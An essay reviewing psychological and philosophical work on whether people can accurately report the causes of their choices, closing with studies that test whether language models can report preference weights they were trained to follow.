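People who can recognise their own weights also can't necessarily state them. In two earlier studies, Reilly and Doherty found that people were surprisingly good at picking out their own weights, but the actual weights predicted further judgements better than the stated ones in almost every case. Interviews may help. Ikomi and Guion interviewed 19 flight instructors about how they made their judgements, and for 12 of them, their accounts predicted the judgements better than the estimated weights did.

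### A hundred homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, thought that earlier researchers had underestimated the accuracy of people's reports by assuming that everyone adds up weighted features. Many people take short cuts. They may decide on one feature alone, treat everything they care about as equally important, or notice which option is better on a feature but not by how much. Someone who looks only at the rent can describe her method accurately, but a researcher who has fitted the wrong model may think she is mistaken. Morris and colleagues therefore fitted six versions of the model, with different combinations of short cuts, to each person's choices. The full weighted sum best described the choices of only 40% of people.

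The participants were American adults recruited online. After exclusions, 237 people in one study and 251 in another chose between imaginary homes, and 235 chose between real films, knowing that they would have to watch the trailer for one of their choices. Each person made 100 choices between two options, shown in a table of nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice. They were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't know that they would have to describe it. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each feature and said whether they had used each shortcut.

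The average correlation between a person's actual and stated weights was .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 for films. Before learning the results for homes, 147 decision scientists predicted .44 on average. Only three predicted .80, and none predicted more. People were less accurate about their shortcuts. About 35% of those choosing homes and 47% of those choosing films described their whole method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

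These correlations are high partly because about half of those choosing homes used a single feature and could get a perfect score by naming it. Without the people who used a single feature, the averages were .75 and .82 for homes, and .52 for films. When Morris and colleagues looked only at the three features that mattered most to each person, the average for films fell to .42, so some of the accuracy probably came from knowing which features hadn't mattered.

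The flat hunter's correlation of .80 and average error of 0.13 happen to match the averages in the first study of homes. The comparison is loose because the homes had nine features and the weights didn't have to add up to 1. Still, people could produce averages like these while making a sizeable mistake about the main influence.

Morris and colleagues recruited observers to test whether people had worked out their weights by watching themselves choose. Each observer saw all 100 of one person's choices, pressed the same buttons, and then estimated that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by .17 for homes and .25 for films, or roughly .63 and .32. The choosers' estimates accounted for twice as much of the variation in actual weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films.

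This is a much harder comparison than Nisbett and Wilson's, whose outsiders had only a description of the situation. But people can be more accurate than an observer without having introspected on their choices. A woman who has lived beside a main road may know before she makes any of the choices that she can't stand traffic. Morris and colleagues point out that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that observers similar to the person choosing in age, race and so on did no better than other observers. These findings make some explanations less likely, but two women of the same age and race can easily disagree about traffic, so private knowledge remains a possible explanation, as it did when students described their choice of college better than their parents could.

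In a recent student thesis, Farber (2026) found much lower accuracy for food choices. Farber had 471 people make 27 choices between foods with nine features, then rank the features. Only 12.9% ranked first the feature that had most influenced their choices, barely more than the 11% expected by chance. People may know less about why they choose foods than why they choose homes. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, and Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that they needed a large number. If the estimated weights are mostly noise, even a perfect report will not match them.

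When a woman choosing a home says that she cared most about a quiet street, she comes close to stating her purpose. People's accuracy about such weights therefore gives some support to their reports of what they want. It gives less support to their reports of cues, because Morris and colleagues printed every influence they asked about in the table and listed it again in the questions. A person may have given more weight to whatever appeared in the top row, but no question asked about that. The passenger has no such list to offer the driver, and if he made one, he might well leave out the look of the junction.

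### What passes through short-term memory

People can report some influences and not others, perhaps partly because they attended only to some. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, developed this idea into a theory of when to trust what people say about their thinking. In their model, whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time. She can put an item into words while it is there. Some of this information also passes into long-term memory, but she may not be able to retrieve it later.

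Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head might hold 315 (7 times 45) in mind while she works out the rest, so she can report it as a step. If she adds 3 and 4, the answer comes straight from long-term memory, and she has no step to report. Practice can turn the first kind of task into the second. Ericsson and Simon think that the steps of a practised skill stop passing through short-term memory, which makes the skill much faster and its steps impossible to report. This would explain why Watt's observers found so little between the noun and their reply, and why the driver knows so little about her left turn.

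On this theory, a trustworthy report concerns something the person attended to on a particular occasion. She gives it at the time or very soon afterwards, in answer to a question that doesn't require her to explain, generalise or guess. Researchers who interviewed pilots returning from combat followed part of this rule by asking about particular occasions. They had the pilots recall a time when they had felt badly disoriented and say what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on.

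The wording of the question matters too. If an experimenter asks "Did you use this as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything. Her report is better evidence if she mentions the subgoal unprompted and it fits with what she did. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" is worse still, because she can answer it in several ways. She may know the procedure she followed, or generalise from the few occasions she remembers. She may also do one of the tasks again and watch herself, like the man in Hull's example who finds out how he buttons his coat by moving his hand. Or she may say how people ought to do such tasks.

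Morris and colleagues asked a very general question about 100 choices, and only after people had made them all. By Ericsson and Simon's standards this is a poor way to get an accurate report, yet people did well. They may have used the same procedure throughout and known what it was, an exception Ericsson and Simon allow for. Someone who always chose by rent, for example, could report that without remembering any particular choice.

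To avoid forgetting, researchers can have people think aloud while they work. Ericsson and Simon expected this to slow people down slightly without changing how they think, as long as nobody asks them for explanations. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested this claim with four tasks in *The validity of verbal protocols*. Thinking aloud changed how accurately people did simple addition and how well they chose between gambles, and it generally slowed them down. But when people reported their thinking afterwards, they forgot or invented a substantial amount in all four tasks. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) likewise found that thinking aloud generally revealed more about how people reached their decisions than asking them later did.

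If the driver had been thinking aloud, her passenger might have heard "I must ring her back tonight... oh no, this is the office." That would be good evidence that she hadn't decided to go to the office, but he couldn't learn from it what the cue was. Even if she had said "there's the junction" just before she turned, he would know only that she had noticed the junction first, and she had presumably also noticed it on the Saturdays when she turned right.

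### Asking a fair question

Since a person may know more than a question brings out, Newell and Shanks set four conditions for a fair test of awareness. The test should be *reliable*, so that things that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to look sensible, don't affect the answers. It should be *relevant*, covering only information that bears on the behaviour. It should be *immediate*, so that the person has no time to forget. It should also be *sensitive*, giving her the best chance of remembering, for instance by showing her the same material again.

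They use these conditions to criticise an experiment in which Evans and colleagues taught people to predict how well job applicants would do from their scores on several ability tests. People's ratings of the tests didn't always match how they had used them, and Evans and colleagues concluded that much of the learning was unconscious. But people gave the ratings only after 40 further predictions without feedback, and each session included three different jobs whose tests all had the same labels, A to F, so people could easily have mixed up the tests.

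Lagnado and colleagues asked people, immediately after each prediction, to rate how much they had relied on each piece of information. The researchers estimated the actual weights from a moving window of recent predictions to track changes as people learned. The ratings and the actual weights agreed closely, and people soon distinguished strong from weak predictors on both measures. Giving ratings didn't change how well people predicted, though it may have led them to think about the task more deliberately.

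The condition of relevance is the most useful one for reports of purpose. Newell and Shanks imagine a man who orders spinach in a restaurant because he believes it is healthy, having been told by his mother as a child that it is a good source of iron. His present belief guides his choice, so he has not overlooked an unconscious influence if he doesn't mention his mother. They defend Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers in a similar way, arguing that the position of the stockings may have affected only the order in which the shoppers compared them.

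The spinach eater names what guides him now and leaves out how it came to guide him. The coffee drinker's supposed mistake is the opposite, since she names what sent her to the kitchen four years ago and leaves out what sends her there today. Under the condition of relevance, his omission is acceptable but hers is not, provided that the sight of the kitchen really does prompt her and she no longer believes that coffee will wake her up.

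Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence for unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that there is little convincing evidence for an intelligent unconscious that weighs up complicated choices, but worry that readers will conclude that unconscious influences don't exist. A practised turn at a junction, for example, doesn't require that kind of intelligence. Sher and Winkielman (2014) explain that these studies compare what people know with what they say they know, so a poor question about awareness can produce a mismatch by itself. A very sensitive question, however, may suggest an answer that the person didn't have before.

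### Plural nouns

It can be hard to tell whether someone has failed to notice a cause, as an old dispute about conversation shows. In the 1950s the psychologist Joel Greenspoon asked people to say whatever words came to mind, one after another, and murmured "mmm-hmm" each time they said a plural noun. They began to say more plural nouns, and the effect remained when he excluded those who had worked out the connection. According to *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, an early follow-up, his subjects could not report either the murmur or the change in what they said. A reward seemed to have altered their behaviour without their knowledge.

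Don Dulany repeated the experiment and questioned people more closely. Dixon (1966) reports in *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* that nobody mentioned plural nouns, but 34 people thought the experimenter was studying their associations, and 11 of them said he murmured when they stayed in the same category. These 11 showed a clear increase in plural nouns. Those who mentioned only associations showed a moderate increase, and those with no theory showed no greater increase than people who had heard no murmurs.

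For example, a man might say "carrots", hear "mmm-hmm", and decide to keep naming vegetables. He says "onions", "leeks" and "turnips", all plural because people usually list vegetables that way, and the murmurs continue. To the experimenter, who murmurs after plural nouns, he seems to have learned to say them without being able to report it. But he has been following a rule he could state if asked. He is wrong about what prompts the murmurs, though his rule may accurately describe how he chooses his words.

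*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) argues that in many learning experiments, people who can't state the experimenter's rule have often learned something else that is enough to do the task, such as particular examples or fragments of them. An experimenter who asks only about the rule will then underestimate what they know.

In reply, Greenspoon suggested that a speaker's words can cue his next words, so that "onions" brings on "leeks" without any plan. When an interviewer questions him, he looks back over what he said, notices that it was mostly vegetables, and describes the pattern. His answer would then describe his behaviour accurately but would have played no part in producing it.

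Dulany later tried to show that people's conscious intentions came before their responses. He measured how far people intended to give the rewarded response, whether they believed it was the correct one, and what they thought earned the reward. Their performance correlated .71 with their intentions, .57 with their beliefs about the correct response and .36 with their beliefs about the reward, which is the order he had predicted. But people gave these answers after the experiment, so they could have inferred their intentions from what they had done.

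Other results are mixed. In an experiment by Levin, some people who had seemed unaware of the rule in a short interview proved to be aware of it in a longer one, and they were the ones who had learned. They may have known the rule already, or the longer interview may have helped them work it out. Dixon and Oakes tried to stop people from forming theories by giving them a difficult colour-naming task between trials. These people learned as much as those without the task, but how much they learned was no longer reliably related to what they said about the rule. This suggests that a reward can change what people say even if they can't report a rule, at least when their minds are busy.

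The best test would separate the two rules. If the man is following categories, he should say "garlic" and "spinach" as readily as "carrots". If the murmur has strengthened plural nouns, he should also say more of them outside the vegetable category, perhaps "hammers" or "clouds". Similarly, if the coffee drinker says she goes to the kitchen because it is three o'clock, but her daily meeting always ends then, her explanation will predict her trips perfectly until the meeting time changes.

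### Catching the moment

Most of these difficulties arise because people answer late and in general terms. The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades trying to avoid both problems. In his method, a person goes about her day wearing an earpiece that beeps at random, typically six times. At each beep she notes what she was experiencing just before it, and within a day an interviewer spends an hour going through the notes with her. The interviewer asks what, if anything, she was experiencing at that moment, and doesn't accept general statements such as "I'm always talking to myself". Hurlburt treats the first day as training and discards its results.

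People often learn something about their experience this way. One man, Donald, said beforehand that he was mostly anxious, but many of his samples described anger at his children. He denied being angry until Hurlburt's team showed him the samples. Others discovered that they have thoughts with definite content but no words or images, as Bühler had claimed people do. When two researchers independently interviewed the same people and classified their reports, the classifications largely matched. This suggests that the interviews are reliable, but, as with Titchener's trained observers, agreement doesn't prove that the reports are true.

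The method is much less useful for identifying causes. If a beep had sounded just before the driver's turn, she would probably have reported the worry about her phone call. That report would be better than what she remembered at dinner, but it wouldn't show what caused her to turn, because even a perfect description of one moment leaves out what she would have done if something in it had been different.

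Enough samples can still provide evidence about causes. The coffee drinker could find her cue by comparing the records from two months of beeps at three in the afternoon, but a colleague with the same records could find it too. Her own reports would matter mainly for her tiredness, which the colleague couldn't observe.

Morris and colleagues suggest that training people to attend to their choices as they make them could help them describe those choices more accurately, but they haven't tested this. The existing evidence is not very encouraging. In MacCoun's experiment, students who paid special attention to how they were judging were no more accurate than the rest, though they had only been instructed to do so and hadn't practiced for weeks.

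A proper test would have to include an influence that people aren't looking for. Researchers could train one group and not another, then have both make 100 choices between homes. For half the choices, they could print one feature a little more brightly than the others, since such subtle visual changes can affect what people choose. Trained people might describe their weights for rent and size more accurately without knowing that the printing had changed those weights. In that case, training would have improved their reports of what they attended to. If they could also say how far the printing had shifted their choices, and observers who had seen the same tables couldn't, that would be much stronger evidence that they had learned to notice a cue affecting their choices.

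## Whether stating a reason is reporting a cause

A researcher who compares people's choices of homes with the reasons they give assumes that they are trying to say what influenced them. They may only be saying what is good about the home they chose. Suppose a friend asks a woman why she took the flat by the park, and she says that it is quiet. If it turned out that bright printing in the advertisement had swayed her, she could reply that the flat is still quiet, and that this was what he wanted to know.

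Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether giving a reason is a way of reporting a cause. The answer affects what the experiments can show, because if people aren't naming a cause when they give a reason, the experiments can't show that they named the wrong one.

### Knowing what one is doing without looking

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, argued that reasons and causes are different kinds of answer to the question "Why?". She defined an intentional action as one to which a certain sense of that question applies. A person can reject the question by saying "I did not know I was doing that", but "For no particular reason" counts as an answer.

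Anscombe's main example is a man working a pump. He moves his arm up and down, which pumps water into a house, and because the water is poisoned he is also poisoning the people who live there. His arm casts a shadow on the rock behind him. These are all descriptions of one action, but he may not know that all of them are true. If he hasn't noticed the shadow, he isn't making it intentionally.

If someone asks the man in Anscombe's example why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping. If they ask why he is pumping, he can say that he is filling the house's water supply, and so on until he gets to the poisoning. According to Anscombe, these answers describe an order among the things he is doing, not what goes on in his mind. He could be thinking about something unrelated the whole time. She also holds that calling the pumping intentional does not refer to an extra feature that accompanies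 it.

He still has to know what he is doing, and Anscombe says he knows it without observation. People can usually tell how they are moving their limbs without looking, and she thinks they know their intentional actions in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* gives the example of someone reading an article, who doesn't need to look in a mirror to know she is reading.

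It is harder to see how the man could know without looking that he is filling the water supply, since the pipe might have burst. Anscombe compares him to someone who directs the construction of a building he can't see, by giving orders for every part of the work. If all goes well, he knows what the builders have done because he told them to do it.

Anscombe considers where the mistake lies when words and actions don't match. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, his mistake is in the shopping, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's notes. For Anscombe, a statement of what one is doing is like the shopping list because, unlike a record, it sets a standard for the action.

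Some answers to "Why?" do give causes. A woman who knocks a cup off a table might say "A noise startled me", which explains the movement without giving a reason for it. Anscombe calls this mental causality, and thinks people can know such causes without observation too. Revenge looks similar because it also involves a past event, as in "I killed him because he killed my brother." But the killer sees his brother's death as a harm to be repaid, whereas the startled woman doesn't see the noise as a reason to knock the cup off the table. Anscombe accepts that the distinction between reasons and mental causes is not always sharp. Someone who says "I put it down because he told me to" may have jumped at the sound of the order, decided to obey it, or done something in between.

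If people can know some causes of their movements this way, the driver might be able to report her cue. But a bang is a much easier cause to report than the look of a junction that the driver has passed hundreds of times. A bang is hard to miss, and everybody knows that bangs make people jump, so Nisbett and Wilson could say that the startled woman is applying a common belief.

On Anscombe's view, people can't give just any reason for what they do. She says that someone can't be doing one thing in order to bring about another if they accept that the first won't bring about the second. So if the coffee drinker agrees that decaffeinated coffee won't wake her up and still fills her cup with it, she can't claim to be doing it in order to wake up. We can apply this test to her reason without treating the reason as a cause.

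### Davidson's "because"

*Intention* was written when many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Donald Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus. He did it in a 1963 paper, which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

Davidson thinks that a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that her action is of that kind. The attitude could be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. When someone flips a switch, for example, she may want the light on and believe the switch will turn it on. She may also be alerting a burglar without knowing it. Her wish for light explains why she flipped the switch but isn't her reason for alerting the burglar, even though the two are the same action. Davidson agrees with Anscombe about this but disagrees with her about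 what connects the reason to the act.

His argument uses an example from the philosopher A. I. Melden, in which a man approaches a turn in his car and raises his arm to signal. To give him two reasons, suppose that he also sees a friend on the pavement and would like to wave. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The man wants to signal, believes that raising his arm would be a signal, and raises his arm.
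2. All of this could be true even if he raised his arm only to greet his friend.
3. So "he raised his arm because he wanted to signal" means more than that he had this reason and did what it recommended.
4. Describing the rules of the road, or the part that signalling plays in driving, doesn't supply what is missing, since these are the same whichever reason he acted on.
5. A cause would supply it. If he was signalling, his wish to signal helped to produce the movement, and if he was only waving, it did not.
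6. Therefore, unless someone has a better account of the "because", a reason that explains an act is a cause of it.

The first three steps are hard to deny. People often have a good reason for doing something but do it for a different one, and hypocrisy would be hard to understand if they didn't. The conclusion is less secure because it assumes there is no better account.

An opponent could say that the man was signalling if he was directing his arm at the drivers behind him, so that he would have kept it up until they slowed down, even if his friend had already waved back. Tolman identified the kitten's purpose in much the same way. Davidson could ask why the man would have kept his arm up, and the obvious answer is that he wanted to signal. The opponent can accept that answer but deny that it names a cause, which returns them to their original disagreement.

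Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that opponents have met Davidson's challenge in more than one way, but defends Davidson's conclusion with a different argument. People often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if their reasons cause their actions and an astonishing coincidence if they don't. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* relies instead on the case of the man who had two reasons and acted on only one. To explain why he acted on that one, Davidson's defenders have to say that it was stronger. Their opponents can say that too, but this reply works only if they can explain what makes a reason stronger without saying that it did more to produce the act.

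Davidson doesn't claim that a reason explains every act it causes. Suppose the man's eagerness to wave to his friend makes his arm jerk upwards. His wish to wave has caused the movement, but he hasn't waved. A full account would need to specify the right kind of causation, which Davidson admits he hasn't done.

Melden doubted that any event in the man's mind could have caused him to raise his arm. Davidson answers that the man noticed his turn coming up and signalled at that moment, while lasting purposes and habits gave direction to the whole drive. So a reason can be a cause even if the agent has had the same wish for years, because something he notices sets off the act at a particular time. Davidson adds that we can learn what the man noticed by asking why he raised his arm *when he did*. Similarly, the driver's passenger might learn more by asking "Why did you turn just there?" than by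 asking why she turned. But Davidson doubts that people can always answer such questions, and the driver can't tell her passenger about a cue she never noticed.

Davidson argues that reasons can be causes even though people give them quickly and without evidence, because knowing a cause doesn't always require repeated observations. Someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing any law about rocks and windows. But Davidson accepts that people can be wrong about their own reasons. In his example, someone who poisons Charles wants to save him pain and also wants him out of the way. The poisoner may be mistaken about which motive made him do it, particularly since one is more pleasant to admit.

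This shows that a person could know a cause without collecting evidence, but not how the poisoner could tell his motives apart. Watching a rock hit a window gives a person a basis for judging the cause, but Davidson doesn't say what basis the poisoner has.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran thinks that people often know their own attitudes because they settle those attitudes themselves. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you look at the clouds rather than search your mind for a belief about rain. You decide what you believe by deciding whether it will rain. Philosophers call this transparency, but it is a different idea from Harman's claim about seeing a tree.

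Moran distinguishes two questions a person can ask about herself. The theoretical question is what she believes or intends, judging by the evidence, and the deliberative question is what she *should* believe or do. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can look at his record and predict that he will gamble again by Friday. But if he treats his resolution as just more evidence about what he will do, he has already stopped relying on it, because the resolution lasts only as long as he stands by it.

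A statement of purpose can work the same way. When the driver tells her passenger "I'm going to the shops", she commits herself to going there, and he can complain if she doesn't. An observer with a complete record of her Saturdays could make a better prediction but couldn't make the commitment for her. People also need to know what others think in order to reason together. Winokur (2022) argues that a special way of knowing one's own beliefs helps make such reasoning quick and reliable.

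Moran's account fits present and future purposes much better than past ones. Suppose a colleague asks the coffee drinker what her full cup is for. She thinks for a moment and decides to drink it to stay awake for a meeting at four. That is now her purpose, and she knows it because she has just adopted it. But she filled the cup before she thought of the meeting, so her decision can't have brought her to the kitchen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that theories in which people shape the states they report naturally apply to a person's current mental life, or perhaps to the immediate future.

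Moran's defenders could answer that people don't usually change their minds from one minute to the next. If the coffee drinker now wants to stay awake, she probably wanted to when she stood up. This reply is reasonable, but it treats her present decision as evidence about the past, and a fresh judgement can be a poor guide to an earlier choice, as in the card trick.

Even statements about the present may not settle much. Bortolotti, in *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving*, describes a tension between Moran's account and evidence that people who give reasons report attitudes that don't match their earlier attitudes or their later behaviour. The mismatch with earlier attitudes is no great problem for Moran, since people can change their minds by thinking, but the mismatch with later behaviour is worse, because a commitment is supposed to affect what one does.

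Moran could say that a broken commitment isn't a false report. If the gambler resolves on Monday to stop and gambles again on Friday, he has let himself down, but he may have been right on Monday about what he intended. That seems correct for a single lapse. If he lapsed nearly every time, though, other people would stop asking what he intended and look at his record instead. Opponents of Moran's approach think that even people's knowledge of their own intentions needs empirical support. *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (Gertler, 2018) defends this view against the charge that it makes us mere observers of our own thoughts.

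### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers thinks that people have no special way of knowing most of their attitudes. In his view, a single mental faculty attributes beliefs, desires and decisions both to oneself and to others, and it evolved for understanding others. This faculty can't detect a decision directly and can only interpret sensory evidence.

This evidence includes more than a person's behaviour. As the coffee drinker walks to the kitchen, she may feel her eyes drooping, picture a cup, and say "coffee" to herself. She interprets all this as wanting a coffee to wake her up. The interpretation is fast and she doesn't notice it, so it seems to her that she simply knows what she wants. Her colleague could have interpreted the walk in the same way, but he couldn't have heard her inner speech.

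Carruthers's main evidence is that people confabulate. They sincerely report decisions they never made, and they can't tell these reports from their accurate ones. The split-brain patient P.S., for example, explained his choice of the shovel as readily as his choice of the chicken. Carruthers argues that this shouldn't happen if people have direct access to their decisions. He concludes that they also interpret themselves in ordinary cases.

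But people might have direct access to many of their decisions and rely on interpretation only when that access fails. A man who can't remember whether he locked his door may infer that he did because he always does, but it doesn't follow that he never remembers locking it. Carruthers's theory has the advantage of needing only one method, interpretation. A theory with two methods has to explain why people don't notice when they switch between them, though people are often unsure whether they remember something or have worked it out.

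Carruthers's theory is also hard to test against the measurements of accuracy. People described their own weights better than observers who had watched them make the same choices, which might suggest that they had direct access to how they chose. Carruthers can say that they had better sensory evidence, such as a sinking feeling at the mention of traffic. He does predict that a person with no sensory evidence of an attitude won't attribute it to herself. Researchers could test part of this prediction by having people repeat a nonsense syllable aloud while they choose, which should disrupt their inner speech. It would support him if they lost their advantage over observers, but if they kept it, he could still appeal to images and feelings.

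### Looking for a good reason

In *Knowing Our Reasons*, Keeling (2018) agrees with Carruthers that the unconscious processing behind self-knowledge resembles the processing behind knowledge of other people. But she also holds a view like Moran's, that the person herself finds out why she believes something by considering what would justify believing it.

Keeling describes reaching for sunblock in a supermarket because she believes the weekend will be sunny. Her friend Lizzy asks why she thinks so, and she says the clouds look fine. When Lizzy tells her the forecast is for rain, she changes her mind and withdraws her hand. Keeling only has to think about the weather to know her reason, but Lizzy has to find it out from what Keeling says and does.

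Keeling distinguishes three things that people call reasons. The clear sky is her *motivating* reason, the one she bases her belief on. The fact that she hadn't checked the forecast also helps to explain her belief, but it is a *purely causal* reason, since she didn't treat it as a sign of sunshine. A *normative* reason is a consideration that supports a belief or an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. Keeling agrees with Davidson that motivating reasons are causes, but claims special access only to motivating reasons, not to purely causal ones.

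The distinction between motivating and purely causal reasons explains a good deal about Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. Hardly anyone thinks stockings are better because they are on the right, so position was at most a purely causal reason for choosing them. A shopper who didn't know about any effect of position could still have known her motivating reason. But her answer could also have been false, because she may have thought of the stockings' better quality only when the interviewer asked.

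Keeling, in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, also turns confabulation into an argument against Carruthers. She thinks we have a rational obligation to know the reasons for our attitudes, and that people confabulate because they want to have met it. That would explain why the shoppers praised the stockings instead of shrugging. Since such an obligation makes most sense if people can usually meet it, she takes confabulation as evidence that people have special access to their reasons.

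The explanation is plausible, but its last step is doubtful. People can feel obliged to know things they have no good way of knowing. A witness, for example, may feel he ought to be able to identify a thief he saw for two seconds. The shoppers may also have felt obliged only to defend their choice, and a good reason would do that whether or not it had caused the choice.

Keeling's method also runs into Davidson's problem. To find out whether you believe something, you can ask whether it is true. *The transparency method and knowing our reasons* (2019) acknowledges that it is less clear what to ask to find out *why* you believe it. If the man in the car asks himself what would justify raising his arm, he will think of both the turn and his friend. Both are good reasons, and weighing them won't tell him which one made him raise his arm.

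Keeling argues in her thesis that a person who has a motivating reason is always in a position to know it, but she accepts that people's reports of their reasons are not especially reliable. Both claims can be true, since someone could be able to find her real reason and still name a better-sounding one. *Knowing our Reasons* (Keeling 2021) defends the more modest claim that people learn why they act in this special way at least sometimes. The experiments are compatible with that claim, but they make it harder to know whether a particular answer is one of those times.

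### What the driver has said

Suppose the driver on her way to the shops explains her left turn by saying "I was going to the office." Anscombe could call this a false statement of intention. The driver would have turned right if her passenger had pointed out just before the junction that the left turn led away from the shops. A better answer to "Why are you driving to the office?" would have been "I didn't know I was", which rejects the question. "I'm going to the shops" is true, and the mistake is in her driving, as Amaya also thought.

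Davidson would reach the same verdict on different grounds. "I was going to the office" is false because the driver had no wish to go there that could have caused the turn. "Sorry, habit" may give a true cause, but it doesn't give a reason. The same is true of the junction, which Keeling would class as a purely causal reason. If the driver looks for something that would have justified turning left, she may cite the floods on the other road, which had nothing to do with the turn.

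On Moran's account, she could make "I'm going to the office" true by deciding to stop there, but no decision can make "I *was* going to the office" true. For Carruthers, "I was going to the office" and "I'm going to the shops" are both descriptions she reaches by interpretation. She has better evidence for the statement about the shops because she can remember planning the trip, while she has little evidence for the one about the office except the turn.

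If she mentioned the floods only to recommend turning left, her answer would not describe a cause. If everyone in the experiments had been making recommendations like that, we could learn little about self-knowledge from the findings. Some of them may have been, since a shopper who says that a pair of stockings is well made could be talking only about the stockings. But the shoppers who denied that position had mattered were answering questions about what had affected them, and so were the people Mazar and Wood offered money for accurate explanations. It is hard to see their answers as mere recommendations.

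The findings therefore count most strongly against the idea that people can tell what caused an act by thinking about why they did it. They are compatible with Davidson's claim that reasons are causes, because people can still be wrong about which reason caused their act. They are also compatible with Anscombe's account of how people know what they are doing, because the shoppers knew they were choosing stockings. But she can't defend every reason they gave by saying that it was never meant as a cause. If a shopper would have picked whichever pair was on the right, however badly made, she did not pick it because it was well made, and Anscombe's own test should lead to the same conclusion.

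## Language models' reports of their own choices

A researcher could find out whether position decided one particular shopper's choice only by offering her the same stockings again in a different order, with no memory of having chosen before. This is impossible with a person but easy with a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, because a researcher can start each conversation without any record of the last. Researchers can also decide what will influence a model's choices, by training it on examples, and then ask it about the influence. Several groups have therefore borrowed the tests that psychologists use on people. In these studies, a model's report is the text it produces when asked about its own behaviour, and the word "report" doesn't imply any experience behind it.

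### Random preferences

Plunkett and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. They used 100 imaginary agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's two options differed on the same five attributes each time, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers gave every attribute a random weight from −100 to +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

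They then trained both models on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. Each example included the agent's choice but no weights. The models then made new choices for the same agents, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from these choices, as with the flat hunter. The estimates for the two models correlated .84 and .87 with the random weights, so the training had worked.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models saw two condos but gave only weights, so they couldn't infer the weights from a choice. Their stated weights correlated .54 with the actual ones for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Untrained versions' answers to the same question correlated only .10 and −.01 with the trained models' actual weights. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of people's reports therefore doesn't account for these, because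 common beliefs about condos wouldn't help anyone guess a random preference for low ceilings.

The correlations may reflect less detailed knowledge than they seem to. Because the weights can be negative, a model could do well just by getting the direction of each preference right. If the actual weights were spread evenly over the scale, a model that got every direction right but always reported the same strength would have a correlation of about .87. With only four in five directions right, its correlation would be about .52, close to what the models achieved.

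Training the models to report their weights made their reports more accurate. The researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the agents, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The training also improved reports about 100 agents whose choices had not been part of any training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Those correlations rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for the smaller model. Plunkett and colleagues point out that these figures are close to the best found in people, about .80.

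The new agents are a weaker test of self-knowledge, though, because the models presumably chose Jean Valjean's cereal using general ideas about what he would like. An outsider with the same ideas could have given a similar report, a possibility that only random weights rule out.

### Recalling a preference or monitoring a choice

Even a model that reports random weights accurately may not be monitoring its choices. Training it to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught it to answer "low ceilings" when someone asks what Macbeth prefers. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and don't claim that their models introspected. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) describe this alternative to introspection as stored self-knowledge. The doctors who recognised their own prescribing habits after ten months probably relied on something similar.

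A model's stored description of its choices may not match them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose inner workings anyone can inspect. The largest model learned to choose well some time before it could report how it chose. Early in training, its actual weights correlated .82 with the intended ones, but its stated weights correlated only about .25 with its actual ones. Later, these correlations were .92 and .83, although the training included no examples of reporting. Two of the smaller models also learned to choose well, but their stated weights tended to correlate negatively with their actual ones, for reasons nobody has explained.

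Atkinson and colleagues call a report *faithful* if it matches the model's behaviour and *grounded* if it arises from whatever produces that behaviour. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are both. To look for grounding, they built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same agent's preferences and chose well, but only one reported those preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the others, where 1 means the patterns match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

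They checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The models that reported inaccurately needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the full effect.

This is good evidence that accurate reports in these models tend to share a cause with the choices. But a report can share a cause with a choice without the model monitoring its choices. A man who shops from a list can read it aloud when someone asks what he is buying. His answer is grounded because the list also guides his shopping, but he doesn't have to watch himself shop to give it.

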